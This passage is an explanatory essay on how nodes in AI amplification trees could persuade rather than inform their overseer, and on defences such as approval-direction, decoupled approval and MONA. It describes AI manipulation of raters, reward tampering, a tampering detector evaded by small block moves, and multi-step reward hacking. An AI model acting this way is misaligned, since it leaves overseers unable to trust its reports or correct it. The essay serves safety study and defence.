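# Limiting What Each Node Optimizes as a Defence Against Persuasion in Amplification Trees

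## How a tree of AI assistants can persuade its overseer instead of informing it

Amplification is a way of answering questions that are too large for one person. A human splits the question into smaller ones, gives these to several copies of an AI model, and composes an answer from their replies. If the copies can pass on subquestions of their own, the result is an amplification tree. Each copy in the tree is a node, which receives a question and returns an answer. The overseer is the human, with or without AI help, who reads a node's output and provides its training signal, the score or example from which the model learns.

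*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced the set-up as a way to train AI on tasks that lack a training signal. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably grade the design of a city's transit system by looking it over, and waiting to see how the system performs takes a decade. Developers usually train on something measurable that correlates with what they want, such as how satisfied users say they are, but the correlation breaks down under hard optimization.

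Amplification instead builds the signal from small pieces. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the method needs a human who can identify the parts of a big task and do the smallest tasks unaided. For example, someone who could never secure a whole computer network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

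### Amplification and distillation, round by round

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. In each round, H receives a question, puts subquestions to copies of M, and writes an answer after seeing theirs. The trainers collect many of these question-answer pairs and train M to produce the answers directly, without H or subquestions. This training step is called distillation, because one model learns to give the answers that the whole tree would give. The new M then becomes H's helper in the next round.

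In the first round M answers at random, so H ignores it and Amp(M) is just H working alone. M learns the easy answers from this. H can then rely on M for those and get slightly harder questions right, which M learns next. Each round runs only one layer of delegation, but M learns to reproduce the combined result of all the layers so far. If H consults two copies of M per question and M imitates Amp(M) perfectly, then after n rounds M does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) compares the process with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that used a neural network to search many moves ahead and then trained the network to predict the outcome of the search directly.

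Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, and M learned them almost as quickly as a model with access to the correct answers. M needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. The experiments did not test persuasion, because a hand-written program that cannot be persuaded stood in for H. Since late 2025, recursive language models, which call copies of themselves on pieces of a long input, have made trees of AI assistants a working technique.

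### A small tree

Suppose a city official, H, has to decide on a plan for a new tram line. The tree might look like this, with each node's answer after its question:

- Should this plan be approved?
  - Whom would the line serve? "About 40,000 trips a day, mostly by people who now change buses twice."
  - What would it cost in all? "900 million to build and 30 million a year to run, give or take a fifth."
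  - What could go wrong? "The river crossing relies on a soil survey from 1987. If the survey is wrong, the crossing could cost twice as much."

H reads the three answers and decides to hold the plan back until someone does a new survey. Any of the nodes could have put questions to further copies. The cost node, for instance, might have asked about comparable projects and maintenance.

Now suppose one answer is different. When asked what could go wrong, the node replies, "Engineers have reviewed the river crossing, and the design follows current standards." That may all be true. H approves the plan, having become more willing to accept it even though it is no better than before.

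A node persuades its overseer when it makes the overseer more likely to accept an answer by means that don't depend on whether the answer is true or good. Informing also affects acceptance, but the effect depends on the facts. A recent survey would give an informative node something reassuring to report and an old one would not, whereas a soothing sentence works equally well in both cases.

Persuasion, as defined here, requires neither lying nor intent. Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), an early critique of the scheme, argues that "it is easy to manipulate humans with strict truths". H depends on helpers to summarise information and predict what a policy will do, and they could push H toward almost any decision by choosing their phrasing. They wouldn't have to collude, because a bias shared by all copies and some skill at influencing H would be enough.

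### How persuasion gets in

Persuasion can enter through the reward. Suppose the trainers reward the risk node whenever H approves the plan, and H approves after half of the blunt answers and four fifths of the soothing ones. Reinforcement learning will then shift the node toward soothing answers, whether the plan is good or bad, because they earn more reward. Christiano and colleagues warned at the outset that an agent that maximizes reported satisfaction may "effectively manipulate users into providing high ratings". In their experiments, M learned only to predict the answers of Amp(M), but they suspected that many important applications would require a reward.

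Cotra describes the trade-off behind that suspicion. A model that imitates people stays roughly within the range of what people do, while a model rewarded for eventual consequences can discover strategies no person would have found, including some that nobody wanted. Imitation may not remove the risk entirely. Hubinger remarks that a model that chose its output for its consequences might give simpler, less useful answers, because they would make the human who consults it easier to predict.

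A node with no stake in approval can still persuade if somebody asks it to. Suppose a helper one level below H asks such a node, "What should we stress so that the council feels comfortable about the crossing?" A competent, honest answer would be a piece of persuasion. Most questions that invite persuasion will be harder to spot. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano considers a node that asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions look innocent, but answering the second means finding the behaviour that scores highest on a description that is bound to be somewhat wrong, and that behaviour may include keeping the user from correcting the description. Christiano would instead have the node ask what it should do, given its best guess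 about the user's values. Similarly, he says a node shouldn't ask for the fastest way to make toast without also asking for the pros and cons of that method.

Wei Dai doubts that nodes can keep this up. People's sense of what is helpful is mostly implicit, and they draw on it when they see a whole request in context. If the request is split into fragments, they may lose access to much of that knowledge and become literal-minded helpers who can't tell a harmless subquestion from a harmful one. Christiano replies by distinguishing lack of skill from subversion. A node that misreads the user has made a mistake, and he hopes that further amplification will make such mistakes rarer. Hiding something so that the user won't correct it takes an active step, which he thinks training can more plausibly rule out. His reply is fair for deliberate deception, but it helps less with the council question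 above, where the helper takes the active step because it was asked to.

Finally, persuasion can enter through what H does with the answers. Armstrong imagines that H asks many copies of M for a plan, each with a different random start, and stops as soon as one pleases H. No node is rewarded for pleasing H, but distillation then trains the next model on the plans that did. He argues that after a few rounds the models will have become extremely good at manipulating H.

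Manipulative drafts might become common within a few rounds. If one draft in twenty is manipulative and H is twice as likely to accept a manipulative draft as a plain one, each round doubles the odds that a draft is manipulative, from 1:19 at the start to 16:19 after four rounds, when 46 per cent of drafts are manipulative. This assumes that each new model reproduces the accepted mix exactly and that H never notices the manipulation. Screening the drafts might not prevent this, because a screen favours drafts that look clean to H, and Armstrong suspects that a corrupt helper may find it easier than an honest one to look spotless.

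Combining answers has its own weakness, which doesn't depend on training. The non-profit Ought (2020) tested it with people in every role. One expert read a film review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built a small tree of subclaims and quotations to support the claim. A second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

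In the setting Ought studied closely, a false claim got through in 9 of the 49 trees, and in 8 of those 9 the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges examined the inference from the subclaims to the claim and missed the gap. The second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing.

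Ought presented the experiment as exploratory, and the results depend heavily on how the judgments are pooled. Another pooling setting, chosen after the fact, let through only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The experiment also probably understates the problem for trained systems. Its experts had not practised at length against these judges, whereas a model in training could try thousands of arguments and learn which gaps people overlook.

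### Corrigibility and the chain of rounds

Paul Christiano, who devised amplification, hoped to make models corrigible, meaning disposed to keep the overseer informed, in control and able to correct them. He did not expect to get every model's values exactly right, and he thought corrigibility would be easier to learn and harder to lose. *Corrigibility* (2017) lists ways such a system should help people, including finding out whether they built the right AI, avoiding unpleasant surprises, staying in control of their resources, and ensuring that their AI systems keep doing all of this.

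The argument depends on that final item. An agent with slightly distorted values will tend to build successors with the same distortion or a worse one. A corrigible agent may also misunderstand what the overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would like it to understand better, so it builds successors that do. Christiano calls this a basin of attraction, meaning that a system that starts close enough to what the overseer wants will move closer to it.

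The hope for amplification is a proof by induction. If the first model is corrigible, if amplifying any corrigible model M gives a corrigible Amp(M), and if distilling a corrigible Amp(M) gives a corrigible model, then every later model is corrigible too. Nobody has proved that amplification and distillation preserve corrigibility. Cotra lists both steps preserving alignment among the conditions the scheme needs, and Christiano grants in his exchange with Wei Dai that a giant organization of aligned agents can be unaligned.

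*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes how the amplified team is meant to check each newly distilled model it trains. The new model is stronger than the previous model M but much weaker than the team, so the team can pick some of its answers at random, examine the reasoning behind them in depth, and penalize anything subversive.

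Persuasion undermines the chain at this checking step, because every correction depends on the overseer's judgment, which rests on what the helpers report. Suppose the risk node in the tram example has learned to soothe H. If H grows uneasy and asks another copy of M whether the risk node is leaving anything out, that copy will be soothing too. By then, in Armstrong's words, "the tools themselves are corrupted", and the errors that corrigibility was supposed to shrink go into the next round with H's approval. The same problem arises on a more deflationary view of corrigibility. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, understand what went wrong and design a fix, but they can only fix the faults they see.

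Christiano's side does not regard all persuasion as a failure of the scheme. The FAQ accepts that an assistant might accidentally lead its operator to drastic conclusions while reasoning only in ways the operator approves of. It calls this a potentially severe problem but places it outside the agenda's aims, arguing that a very capable human assistant could have the same effect. That comparison is good for a single conversation but weaker for a model trained over many rounds on what this particular operator accepts, since no human assistant has had comparable training.

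### Limits on what a node optimizes

Four defences keep the tree but limit what training pushes each node to optimize. The overseer can reward each step according to whether they approve of it, before seeing its consequences, instead of rewarding a node when the final answer convinces them. Trainers can make the training myopic, so that only a step's own immediate reward reinforces it, regardless of later success. Process-based supervision gives feedback on the reasoning as well as the answer. Finally, designers can try to keep nodes from modelling the overseer, on the theory that a node can't tailor its persuasion without knowing what the overseer believes or likes.

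The value of these limits depends on three disputed points. The first is whether they prevent persuasion at all, since a soothing answer persuades H within a single step, and H rates that step immediately. The second is whether limiting each node also limits the whole tree, since H tends to keep answers that please, which can favour persuasive answers even when no node aims to please. The third is whether the limits still apply after distillation. Christiano and colleagues point out that the final model will generally not follow the decomposition that produced its training data, so it may have no nodes for the rule to apply to.

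## Judging each step instead of rewarding a convincing answer

In the tram example, the risk node learned to soothe because the trainers rewarded it whenever H approved the plan. If H instead rated the node's answer before anyone knew whether the plan would be approved, the node would earn nothing from the approval itself.

Christiano proposed building whole agents this way. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay he first published in 2014, he describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent takes whichever action it expects to bring about some outcome. A node with the goal of getting the tram plan approved would search for an answer that gets it approved, whereas an approval-directed node searches for the answer that H would, on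 reflection, want a helper to give. H would want to hear about the 1987 survey, so a node that correctly predicts H's considered rating will mention it.

### What goes into a rating

An agent judged on each step takes an action only if the action looks good to both the agent and its overseer, H, so the weaker of the two limits its decisions. For example, a chess program that plays whatever H would rate highest makes the moves H believes are good. Those may not be the best moves, so H may have little reason to want the program.

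Christiano replies that H can put much more into rating an action than into making a decision. The agent acts on predicted ratings, so it can aim for the rating H would give after several hours' thought, even when it has to act within a second. H can also rate much smaller steps, such as which line of play the chess program examines next. If H could think hard about each of billions of small choices, the program might play far better than H. And H can use computers and assistants, including earlier versions of the agent.

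The assistants matter most in an amplification tree. Christiano later described a version that engineers could program with ordinary reinforcement learning. The system carries out most of the agent's actions without review but sends a small random share to a human operator, who scores each one between −1 and 1. Training pushes the agent toward actions that the operator would score highly. Before scoring an action, the operator has other agents that work on the same principle look for faults in it. In the tram example, H would read "Engineers have reviewed the river crossing" and ask another node what a worried engineer would want to know that the sentence leaves out. That node would earn its own rating by finding the date of the survey.

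This check works best against deception, which a critic can expose. It can't do much about a threat to the operator, or an attack on the operator's computer that registers approval before any critic speaks. Christiano at first added a filter, a slightly less intelligent program that screened every output before the operator relied on it. He dropped it because the more intelligent agents might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case its limited intelligence would no longer guarantee anything.

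How H assigns ratings also matters. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. The agent believes that H knows whether the bridge will hold. If H gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. H can prevent this by giving a high rating only when the agent knows the bridge is safe, or by penalizing a collapse far more than needless caution. The risk node would respond to all-or-nothing ratings in the same way. If most crossings are safe, it could get a rating of 1 most of the time by calling every crossing safe.

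### The overseer's later beliefs

Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with whatever produces it. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, software computes the reward, and an agent that tries to maximize its predicted reward can gain by rewriting the software to output a huge number. The remedy is to have the agent score the plans it is considering with the current software, instead of predicting what the software will output later. Rewriting the software then looks like a poor plan, because the current version gives it a low score.

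In the hard problem, the score depends on what a human, H, thinks, so an agent that maximizes how much H will like the result can gain by making H easier to please. Demski sees approval-directed agents as applying the earlier remedy again, with H in place of the software. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) spells out the parallel: a plan to brainwash the human gets a low score from the human who has not yet been brainwashed. Its author regards iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as a dead end but wants to keep approval-direction, so the idea has some appeal outside Christiano's programme.

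Two things protect H here. The first is that H, as H is now, would object to being manipulated, but this helps only if H recognizes the manipulation. The second depends on timing and doesn't require H to be vigilant. Suppose a node could make its future work easier by teaching H that questions about old surveys are pedantic. Under an outcome reward, the node benefits from that lesson each time H later approves a plan without asking about them. If H rates single steps, H finishes rating today's answer before forming any later beliefs, so the lesson adds nothing to the node's reward. This holds as long as training doesn't let later ratings reinforce today's answer, which myopic training is meant to ensure.

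A good rating accounts for everything H can foresee about an action's long-term effects. The node can therefore contribute to a tram line that will take a decade to build, guided by H's judgment of each step rather than by a reward at the end.

The 2026 post uses a human analogy. Suppose Alex takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires prizes honesty. Alex would love to have that person's approval, and he might win it with a well-constructed lie. But when he imagines how the person would react to the plan itself, the plan disgusts him. The author suggests that the person Alex imagines plays the same role in his thinking as the overseer does in an approval-directed agent. The analogy shows that a capable mind can sometimes work this way, but it gives less assurance that a trained model will. The author also concedes that Alex may tell the lie anyway if other considerations outweigh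 his pride.

Demski names two problems that approval-direction creates, and *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* leaves both unsolved. The agent has to evaluate far more plans than a person could read, perhaps trillions, so it needs a learned model of the overseer, and that model may be wrong. The agent also has to compete with systems that plan ahead. If it is inventing new materials, it will develop ideas that the present overseer doesn't understand, and a faithful imitation of that overseer won't be able to judge them either. One commenter adds that nothing corrects imagined approval once it drifts from what is actually good.

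### The answer in front of the overseer

A node still has an incentive to mislead H about the answer H is rating now, because a soothing answer can earn a high rating immediately.

Readers of Christiano's essay raised a version of this objection. They argued that if an agent tests each possible action by describing it to a simulated copy of H, then with enough candidates it will find a description that brainwashes the copy into approving. Christiano's side partly answers this for agents that act in the outside world, because the search covers single actions rather than long sequences, and an action that fools H when described need not do anything bad when executed. The second point helps little in an amplification tree, where a node's action is text for H to read, so describing the action and carrying it out are the same thing.

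Christiano also argues that approval-direction fails gracefully. If H rates actions carelessly, he expects the agent to do its job poorly and people to notice soon, whereas a careless goal can produce an agent that works against them. This seems right for many physical tasks, where shoddy work is visible. But when a node answers questions, careless ratings reward whatever looks fine at a glance, so bad answers are hard to notice.

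Christiano's more ambitious answer is to apply approval inside the node as well. A node makes many decisions on the way to an answer, including what to think about next. Suppose it considers working out which wording would calm H. An internally approval-directed node would do this only if H would rate that step highly, and H presumably would not. The node would therefore never find the soothing sentence, even if it would have fooled H. Christiano points out that such an agent may be better than one that maximizes H's approval, because it won't look for mistakes in H's ratings. Those mistakes, he writes, "don't lead to approval for approved reasons".

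This would deal with much of the problem if engineers could build it. Approval can't guide every step, because working out what H would approve of itself takes steps. Christiano accepts that simple routines have to run without consulting anyone, as they do in a goal-directed agent. Neural networks are a harder case because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's internal workings according to how well its outputs score. Unless trainers find a way to rate the internal steps, training will favour whichever steps produce output H likes. Christiano thought the most important question for follow-up was probably whether an intelligent approval-directed agent can avoid goal-directed reasoning internally. Giving feedback on written reasoning is one attempt to rate some of these steps.

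### The overseer has to know what the node knows

If H can see everything relevant about an answer, the present-step problem disappears, because H knows what a soothing answer omits and gives it a low rating. The defence therefore needs an overseer who knows more than the node. Amplification is meant to provide one.

An overseer can be much more intelligent than the AI it trains and still be unable to judge the AI's work. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. In one of his examples, an overseer trains an AI to make original art but can't tell originality from plagiarism. The AI knows which picture it copied, but the overseer might have to search through every picture ever made and could still fail to find the match.

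Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes the case where a strong agent B wants to maximize some value U and oversees a weaker agent A. When A produces an action y, B gives it a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of the true value U(y). If that estimate is efficient relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict where the estimate is wrong, then from A's point of view maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing the true value.

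This condition allows H to make many mistakes, as long as the node can't predict them. If H sometimes overrates an answer for no discernible reason, the node can't exploit the error. But it can exploit even one predictable blind spot. If the node can predict that H will never ask when a survey took place, it can gain by leaving out the date, even if H understands engineering far better than the node does.

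Suppose the node finds a clever argument that H would not have found: measurements of how far a nearby bridge has settled over forty years imply that the riverbed is sound, so the old survey doesn't matter. If H's assistants can follow and confirm the argument, H should approve it, and the tree has done something useful that H could not have done alone. If they find the flaw, H rejects it. The defence runs into difficulty when the assistants can neither confirm the argument nor find a flaw in it.

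Christiano illustrates the choice with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up a large class of things the AI could do for them. Refusing prevents the system from using what it has learned, even though it looks safe. In training, a model learns many patterns that help it predict which actions turn out well, and no procedure guarantees that the overseer will learn all of them from the same data. Competitors who accept actions they don't understand may then build more useful systems.

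Actions also don't divide cleanly into those H understands and those H doesn't, because every action has some consequences that H can foresee and some that H can't. A rule of giving low ratings to confusing answers would catch the argument about the riverbed but miss "Engineers have reviewed the river crossing", which isn't confusing.

Rewarding a node for arguments that H accepts is risky even when H is a very good judge. For illustration, suppose that a node can draw on 1,000 arguments, of which 10 are sound, and that H accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones and only 1 per cent of the unsound ones. H then accepts nine sound arguments and about ten unsound ones, so an accepted argument is slightly more likely to be unsound than sound. Training that rewards only acceptance rewards both kinds equally. Unsound arguments can get through even if the node isn't trying to deceive anyone, because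 a search for arguments that H accepts will also find ones whose flaws H misses.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, makes the same point about review in general: optimization pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that shared weights and training data may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than different people's, so H's critics may share the node's gaps.

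Several remedies try to give H the node's knowledge. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* discusses showing the overseer the thought process behind an action as well as the action. The overseer could then use all the information the agent has, but only by understanding something about how the agent's mind works. Christiano suggested training an agent to choose an action and an explanation together, with a reward equal to the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. If mentioning the 1987 survey's risk adds 0.3 to the node's reward for informativeness but lowers H's rating by 0.5, the node scores higher by leaving it out. The informativeness bonus would have to outweigh the loss in exactly the cases where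 the node has information that would lower its rating, and H can't easily set the bonus that high without knowing what the node has left out.

### Approving of whatever has worked before

H does not always need an argument to judge an answer. People often trust a method because it has worked well before, and Christiano thinks an overseer who gave up this kind of reasoning would lose too much. But he also notes that relying on past results can bring the danger back, even when H never waits to see the consequences of the action under review.

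Suppose someone protects a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. They try several changes, and the alarms stop after one of them, but only because it keeps the detector from picking up attacks. If they judge changes by whether the alarms stop, they will make the same change on every network they look after.

Something similar could happen with the tram. Suppose H has noticed that projects whose risk reports cite a completed engineering review have caused few complaints. The reviews may have been good, but it may also be that reassured councils ask fewer questions and that problems with a bridge's foundations take years to appear. H now gives high ratings to reports that cite a review, and the nodes learn to cite one. H still rates each step before its consequences occur, as the defence requires. But H learned what to approve of from its measurements of earlier outcomes, so the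 nodes are once again training on those measurements.

The effect is weaker than that of a direct outcome reward, because H can ask why the reviews helped and may reconsider the lesson. A person making decisions without any AI could make the same mistake, but in a tree, training systematically searches for answers that fit H's rule of thumb, including those that fit it for the wrong reason.

### Collecting feedback on a different action

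An agent can also influence its feedback by changing the conditions under which H gives it. An assistant might put H in a generous mood or alter the file that stores H's ratings. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed a way to keep training from reinforcing such tampering.

The simplest solution would be to have the agent describe each action to H and wait for a rating before acting. The action then couldn't affect its own rating, but H would have to be present for every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar result without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. It carries out one and asks H to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to make the rated action more or less likely, and doesn't directly adjust the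 probability of the one carried out.

Suppose an agent can either do its work, which H would rate 1, or press a button, which H would rate 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. If H rates the action the agent has just carried out, working is rated 1 and pressing is rated 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupling, H rates an action chosen independently of the one carried out. If the agent presses the button 30 per cent of the time, this adds an average of 3 to the rating of either action. The rating for working then averages 1 + 3 = 4 and the rating for pressing averages 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent learns to work.

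The proof follows the same reasoning. Let k be the action that H rates, δ(k) the honest rating, and c the distortion caused by the action the agent carried out. Policy gradient training, a standard form of reinforcement learning, changes the agent's parameters in proportion to (δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k), where π(k) is the probability of choosing k. The agent draws its two actions independently, so the average contribution of c is the average of c times the average of ∇log π(k). The average of ∇log π(k) is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so on average the distortion doesn't change the training updates.

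Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing them. A separate network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval ratings in place of a human. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The results below are for the policy gradient versions of the approval methods.

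| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. Most results average only two training runs, though Uesato and colleagues report little variation except in ordinary reinforcement learning. The detector did badly because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. Critics may also miss bad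 behaviour when training rewards getting past them.

Both approval methods combine approval with optimizing one step at a time, as the later training method MONA also does. Without decoupling, this combination reduced tampering from 78 to 18 per cent, which was most of the improvement. Agents trained on plain approval still moved the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but they did not go looking for them. They no longer had a reason to set up a later opportunity, though they still had a reason to take one that was already there.

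The guarantee mainly assumes that H's ratings are accurate apart from the tampering, and that the tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action H might be asked about. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if some actions raise the feedback specifically for questions about themselves, which they call self-aggrandizing actions. They suspect the method may still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions at each step, but they leave that to future work.

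A persuasive answer is self-aggrandizing in this sense, because H has to read it to rate it, and reading it raises the rating. This happens even when H rates one draft and the tree uses another. Training will make soothing drafts more common, so even a low starting probability gives limited protection. Decoupling can still stop a node from being rewarded for an answer that makes H more trusting of everything that follows, because the extra trust raises the rating of every draft H might rate by about the same amount.

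## Training each node only on its own step

Besides having each node's answer rated before anyone sees its consequences, the trainers have to keep later ratings from reinforcing earlier answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this, because it makes an action more likely when the rewards that follow are high. A node can therefore learn to give answers that make H more likely to rate the next one highly, even if H judges every step separately.

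*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), combines myopic training with the kind of approval Christiano proposed. It argues that step-by-step feedback isn't enough by itself. If later rewards still affect how earlier steps are trained, an agent learns a process that looks good at each step and also scores well at the end, possibly by means that nobody recognizes as bad. Myopic training prevents this because it optimizes each step only for that step's reward.

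### Three training objectives

Suppose a node in situation sᵢ takes an action a and receives a reward r(sᵢ, a). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximizes the present reward plus the expected later ones:

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here E is an average over the ways things might continue, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The myopic objective keeps only the first term, which amounts to setting γ to zero:

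r(sᵢ, a)

A node trained this way has no reason to do anything that pays off later, such as tracking down the engineer who did the 1987 survey. MONA restores some foresight by adding a second reward:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

The first part, rᴵ, is the immediate reward for the task. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. If H expects that finding the engineer will lead to a better decision, H rewards the search at once. H can consult critics or commission research before making the forecast, but must not wait to see the action's results.

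### Two summaries

Suppose one model summarizes the evidence on the river crossing, then recommends what to do in a second step. H rates both steps. After a balanced summary, H is still worried about the survey and gives the recommendation a lukewarm rating. H finds a slanted summary a little thin, but it leaves H relaxed, so H rates the recommendation higher. The numbers below are invented.

| Summary | H's approval of the summary | H's final rating | Total |
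|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Slanted | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Slanted, in a way H likes | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1.75 |

Without discounting, ordinary training reinforces the slanted summary because its total is higher, 1.6 against 1.4. Discounting doesn't help much, since training still reinforces the slanted summary whenever γ is above one third. Myopic training compares only the approval of the summary itself, so it reinforces the balanced one, 0.8 against 0.7. H only needs to like the slanted summary slightly less, and doesn't need to notice that the slant will affect the final rating.

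In the bottom row the slant itself appeals to H and raises the approval to 0.85. Myopic training now reinforces the slanted summary too.

H might also rate the two summaries equally. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this possibility with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. If the first move of a bad plan earns as much as an honest first move, myopic training doesn't discourage it, and the model's behaviour depends a lot on what it tends to try first. Lindner replied that training wouldn't push the model toward the bad plan either. He also expects honest moves to earn somewhat more in practice, even from an imperfect rater, because preparations for cheating usually look odd. That seems right for an agent that blocks a camera, but a slanted summary may look like a well-written one.

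### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues use the concept of control incentives to describe what myopic training removes. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. The analysis uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision or event to whatever it directly affects. Earlier work on these diagrams showed that a decision has a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward that counts for that decision.

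In ordinary reinforcement learning, every reward from step i onward counts toward the choice of action aᵢ. The action affects the state sᵢ, which affects sᵢ₊₁, and so on until the episode ends at step T, and each state affects its own reward. Every state from step i onward therefore lies on a causal path from aᵢ to a reward that counts. In MONA, only rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ count toward the choice of aᵢ. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect either reward.

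This gives the paper's Theorem 3.1. When a MONA agent takes action aᵢ, it has control incentives on sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, but none on the states sᵢ₊₁ to s_T or the rewards from step i+1 onward. An ordinary agent has control incentives on all of these states and rewards. In the diagram, sᵢ is the state the action directly shapes. For a node in a tree, that state includes the text H is about to read.

Each node therefore still has an incentive to persuade its present approver. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The forecast may give a node more to exaggerate, since it can oversell both its answer and how useful that answer will be to the rest of the tree. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that letting the agent explain its action before H rates it, which is compatible with MONA, makes such cheating more likely.

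The MONA paper defines single-step reward hacking as undesired behaviour that earns a high reward in one action, such as flattering the user. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two actions that only work together. MONA is meant to reduce multi-step reward hacking to the single-step problem, which the paper describes as easier because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer. The designer should make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

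A node whose step is a forty-page report can build up a misleading picture over many pages in a single action. If H rates each paragraph instead, the same build-up takes several actions, and myopic training gives the node no reason to plan it. Smaller steps help less against a single misleading sentence, such as "Engineers have reviewed the river crossing".

The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee how agents will behave. H might prefer a slanted summary for an innocent reason, such as its length, and training would then reinforce that summary even though it also softens the final rating. Farquhar and colleagues accept that agents could find multi-step hacks by accident in this way, but they think this is much less dangerous than agents deliberately searching for them.

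Trainers can also count the rewards of the next few steps and rely on approval for the rest. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable but gives it more opportunity for multi-step hacking. It doesn't always raise the total reward. In one small constructed decision problem, an agent looking one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91.

### Keeping later outcomes out of the approval

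The proof also assumes that later events don't affect rᴬ. Whether this is true depends on how H arrives at the approval, and Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly from safest to least safe.

The most cautious option is for H to imagine finishing the task personally and approve only steps that would help. This restricts the node to plans that H could carry out. A less strict option is for H to estimate how useful the step would be if the node continued, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right choice. Judging a plan is easier than devising and executing one.

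H could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market, but a trader who notices that the slanted summary will make the final rating more lenient has an incentive to bet on a high score. H would see the high forecast but not the reason for it, and would unknowingly approve the summary because of its manipulative effect.

The remaining options rely on outcomes. If H finishes the task in a simulation and uses the resulting score as the approval, the node gains by nudging H toward a high-scoring finish. Trainers might be tempted to use this option in an amplification tree, where H already composes an answer from the nodes' replies, by scoring each reply on how well H's answer does. If the AI finishes the task in a simulation, its incentives are close to those of ordinary training. If H watches the real outcome and passes all the later rewards back, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

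Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step hacking return in an experiment where they based approval on simulated outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which replicates part of their work, treats how to construct approval as an open problem.

### Approval rewritten as a reward

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. One of his objections is that for any approval signal, there is an ordinary reward signal that makes the same behaviour optimal, so far-sighted training can produce any behaviour that myopic training can.

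Let A(s, a) be H's approval of action a in situation s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value Q of an action under the best possible behaviour is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Putting A in place of Q and solving for r gives

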